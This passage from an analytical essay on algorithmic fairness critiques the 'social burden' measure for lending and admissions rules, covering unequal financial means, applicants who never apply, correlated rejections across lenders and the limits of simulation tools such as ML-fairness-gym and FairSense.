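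The credit-score study adjusted only roughly for differences in financial means, because it assigned everyone in a racial group the same cost per point. Differences within a group can be much larger than those between groups. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of money, so that the same sum matters more to people who have less. On that assumption, a $60 fee hurts a family with $300 to spare about 11 times as much as a family with $3,000 to spare.

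Financial means probably help explain who prepares for tests. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) cites research in which 8 percent of lower-income students used a test preparation service, compared with 78 percent of high-income students.

An average can also hide extreme cases. At the college, social burden is 0.39 if all ten qualified applicants are 7.8 points short, and also if two are 39 points short and the other eight get in as they are. If hardship grew with the square of an applicant's burden, total hardship would be five times as great in the second case. The worst-group burden that Barrainkua and colleagues recommend might not reveal the difference, because it is an average within a group. Reporting the full distribution of individual burdens, or the share of qualified applicants with burdens above 1, would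 reveal it.

### Harm beyond the cost of adapting

Social burden leaves out other harms to rejected applicants, and in several situations those harms are large while the burden is small or zero. The best argument for leaving them out is that they are hard to measure and probably rise and fall with burden, since a rule that is harder to satisfy is also likely to take longer to satisfy and to discourage more people.

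Social burden can leave out lost time when it is calculated from a cost per point. Suppose two students each need four more points, at a cost of 0.2. One can retake the test next month, but the other first took it late in 12th grade and has to wait a year to reapply. The calculation gives both students the same burden unless an analyst adds the lost year to the second student's cost.

Some people never apply. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would score well enough but take neither test. A third of college-ready poor students are therefore missing from the applicant pool of any college that requires a test.

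Adding these students to the calculation could make the rule look better. Suppose five of them are added to the college's ten qualified applicants, and all five would score above 60 if they took the test. If individual burden counts only the points a student needs, theirs is zero, so social burden falls from 0.39 to 0.26 even though none of the five goes to college. To avoid this, the analyst would have to count taking the test as part of the adaptation cost.

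Removing a requirement can lead such people to apply. Garg and colleagues quote figures from the University of California, Berkeley, which dropped the GRE, a test for graduate admissions. Applications to its graduate programs rose by 19 percent from the 2019–2020 cycle, and the number of doctoral applicants from underrepresented minorities rose by 42 percent. The pandemic began in the same period, so the policy change may not explain the whole increase.

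Garg and colleagues also show why dropping a test can backfire. Colleges often know less about applicants from unfamiliar schools, and a test score helps them identify the strong ones. In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved the admitted class's academic merit, its diversity and the fairness of individual students' chances in some cases, and worsened all three in others.

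People may also not apply because they expect to fail. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models an employer that screens applicants and then gives those who pass a trial that reveals whether they are qualified. Before applying, candidates know only what share of the people in their group who pass the screening are qualified. They apply if this share is at least as high as the trial's cost to them divided by the value of the job.

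For example, if the trial costs 0.5, people in a group with a share of 0.6 will apply and people in a group with a share of 0.4 won't. Someone in the second group may be qualified and certain to pass the screening. Their individual burden is zero because they wouldn't need to change any features, but they don't apply and so don't get the job. Horowitz and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the employer's choice of screening rule can fully determine which groups apply. These candidates leave no record, unlike the borrowers in Dankloff and colleagues' simulation who quit after denials.

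Insult is harder to study. When an employer rejects the careful non-native speaker for grammatical errors, the burden is tiny, because half an hour of proofreading might have been enough to get the job. The applicant may still resent being taken for careless, perhaps all the more because the reason was trivial. The South African experiment gives only indirect evidence about such feelings. Applicants who stayed rejected viewed their position and prospects less positively, but this could be due to the rejection itself or to not having the money.

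Rejection by one institution also matters more if others make the same decision. Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) argue in *Systemic Fairness* that researchers should study whether a whole system of lenders is fair, not just whether each lender is. In their model, each lender has its own threshold and makes its own errors in estimating whether applicants will repay, and an applicant's outcome depends on all the lenders' decisions.

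Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject only 0.8 percent of qualified applicants. If they use the same score and the same threshold, all three reject the same 20 percent. Each lender's social burden can be the same in both cases, although in the second case 25 times as many qualified people can't get a loan from any of them.

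Applying to other lenders can increase a rejected borrower's burden. *FairSense* points out that these applications may trigger several credit checks, each of which lowers the borrower's score. If each check took off 2 points, a borrower who was 2 points short and tried three more lenders would end up 8 points short. At 0.05 per point, the individual burden would rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Whether simulated figures transfer to real institutions

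Google's ML-fairness-gym designers don't expect its results to transfer directly. *Environments*, their guide, calls the lending and admissions settings toy examples that are "not meant to be realistic representations" of either field. But it also says that insights from the simulations may be useful for designing real systems.

*FairSense* offers one way to get such insights without knowing which assumptions are right. The user lists several plausible values for each unknown, such as how much a declined loan lowers a credit score. The tool then simulates each combination of values many times and ranks the assumptions and design choices by how much they affect long-term fairness. *FairSense* argues that the simulated environment doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because the aim is to find out which of these matter most rather than to predict exact outcomes.

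This approach works only if the user's list includes an assumption close to the truth. The tool repeats each simulation until its average is probably within 5 percent of the value it would reach with unlimited runs. That removes most of the random variation, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption that all the runs share. If every run assumed a fixed cost per point but real costs grew with the square of the change, more runs would not reveal the error.

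Defenders of social burden can reply that the measure is meant for comparing rules, not for calculating how much harm each one does. Milli and colleagues use it this way when they weigh a more accurate threshold against a less burdensome one. Several objections matter less for this purpose. For example, if a college raises its threshold on a single score, social burden can't fall, whether costs are linear or quadratic and even if some labels are wrong.

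This is a good defense of Milli and colleagues' theorems, but it makes the measure less useful in practice. The higher of two thresholds is obviously harder to reach, even without calculating social burden. The calculation is more useful when the comparison isn't obvious, but in those cases the assumptions matter again.

Suppose a college is choosing between a rule based on test scores and a rule based on grades. Qualified applicants would fall short by an average of 6 test points under the first rule and 4 grade points under the second. If each test point costs 0.05 to gain, the first rule has a burden of 0.3. The second has a lower burden only if each grade point costs less than 0.075. The Kenyan survey suggests that people are poor at guessing relative costs, so a college that relied on intuition could easily rank the rules incorrectly.

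Which of two rules does more harm can also depend on how applicants behave. Suppose rule A wrongly rejects one of ten qualified applicants, who is 30 points short, and rule B wrongly rejects five of the ten, who are each 2 points short. At 0.05 per point, social burden is 0.15 under rule A and 0.05 under rule B, so rule B looks better. If a final rejection counts as a loss of 1 and the applicant rejected under rule A gives up, the average loss under rule A is 0.1. Under rule B, the average loss is 0.05 if all five rejected applicants prepare and get in, but 0.5 if none of them prepares.

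Rule B causes less harm only if at least 89 percent of the applicants it narrowly rejects go on to prepare and get in. A college could estimate that share from its own records by checking what fraction of applicants who just missed the threshold reapply and are admitted.
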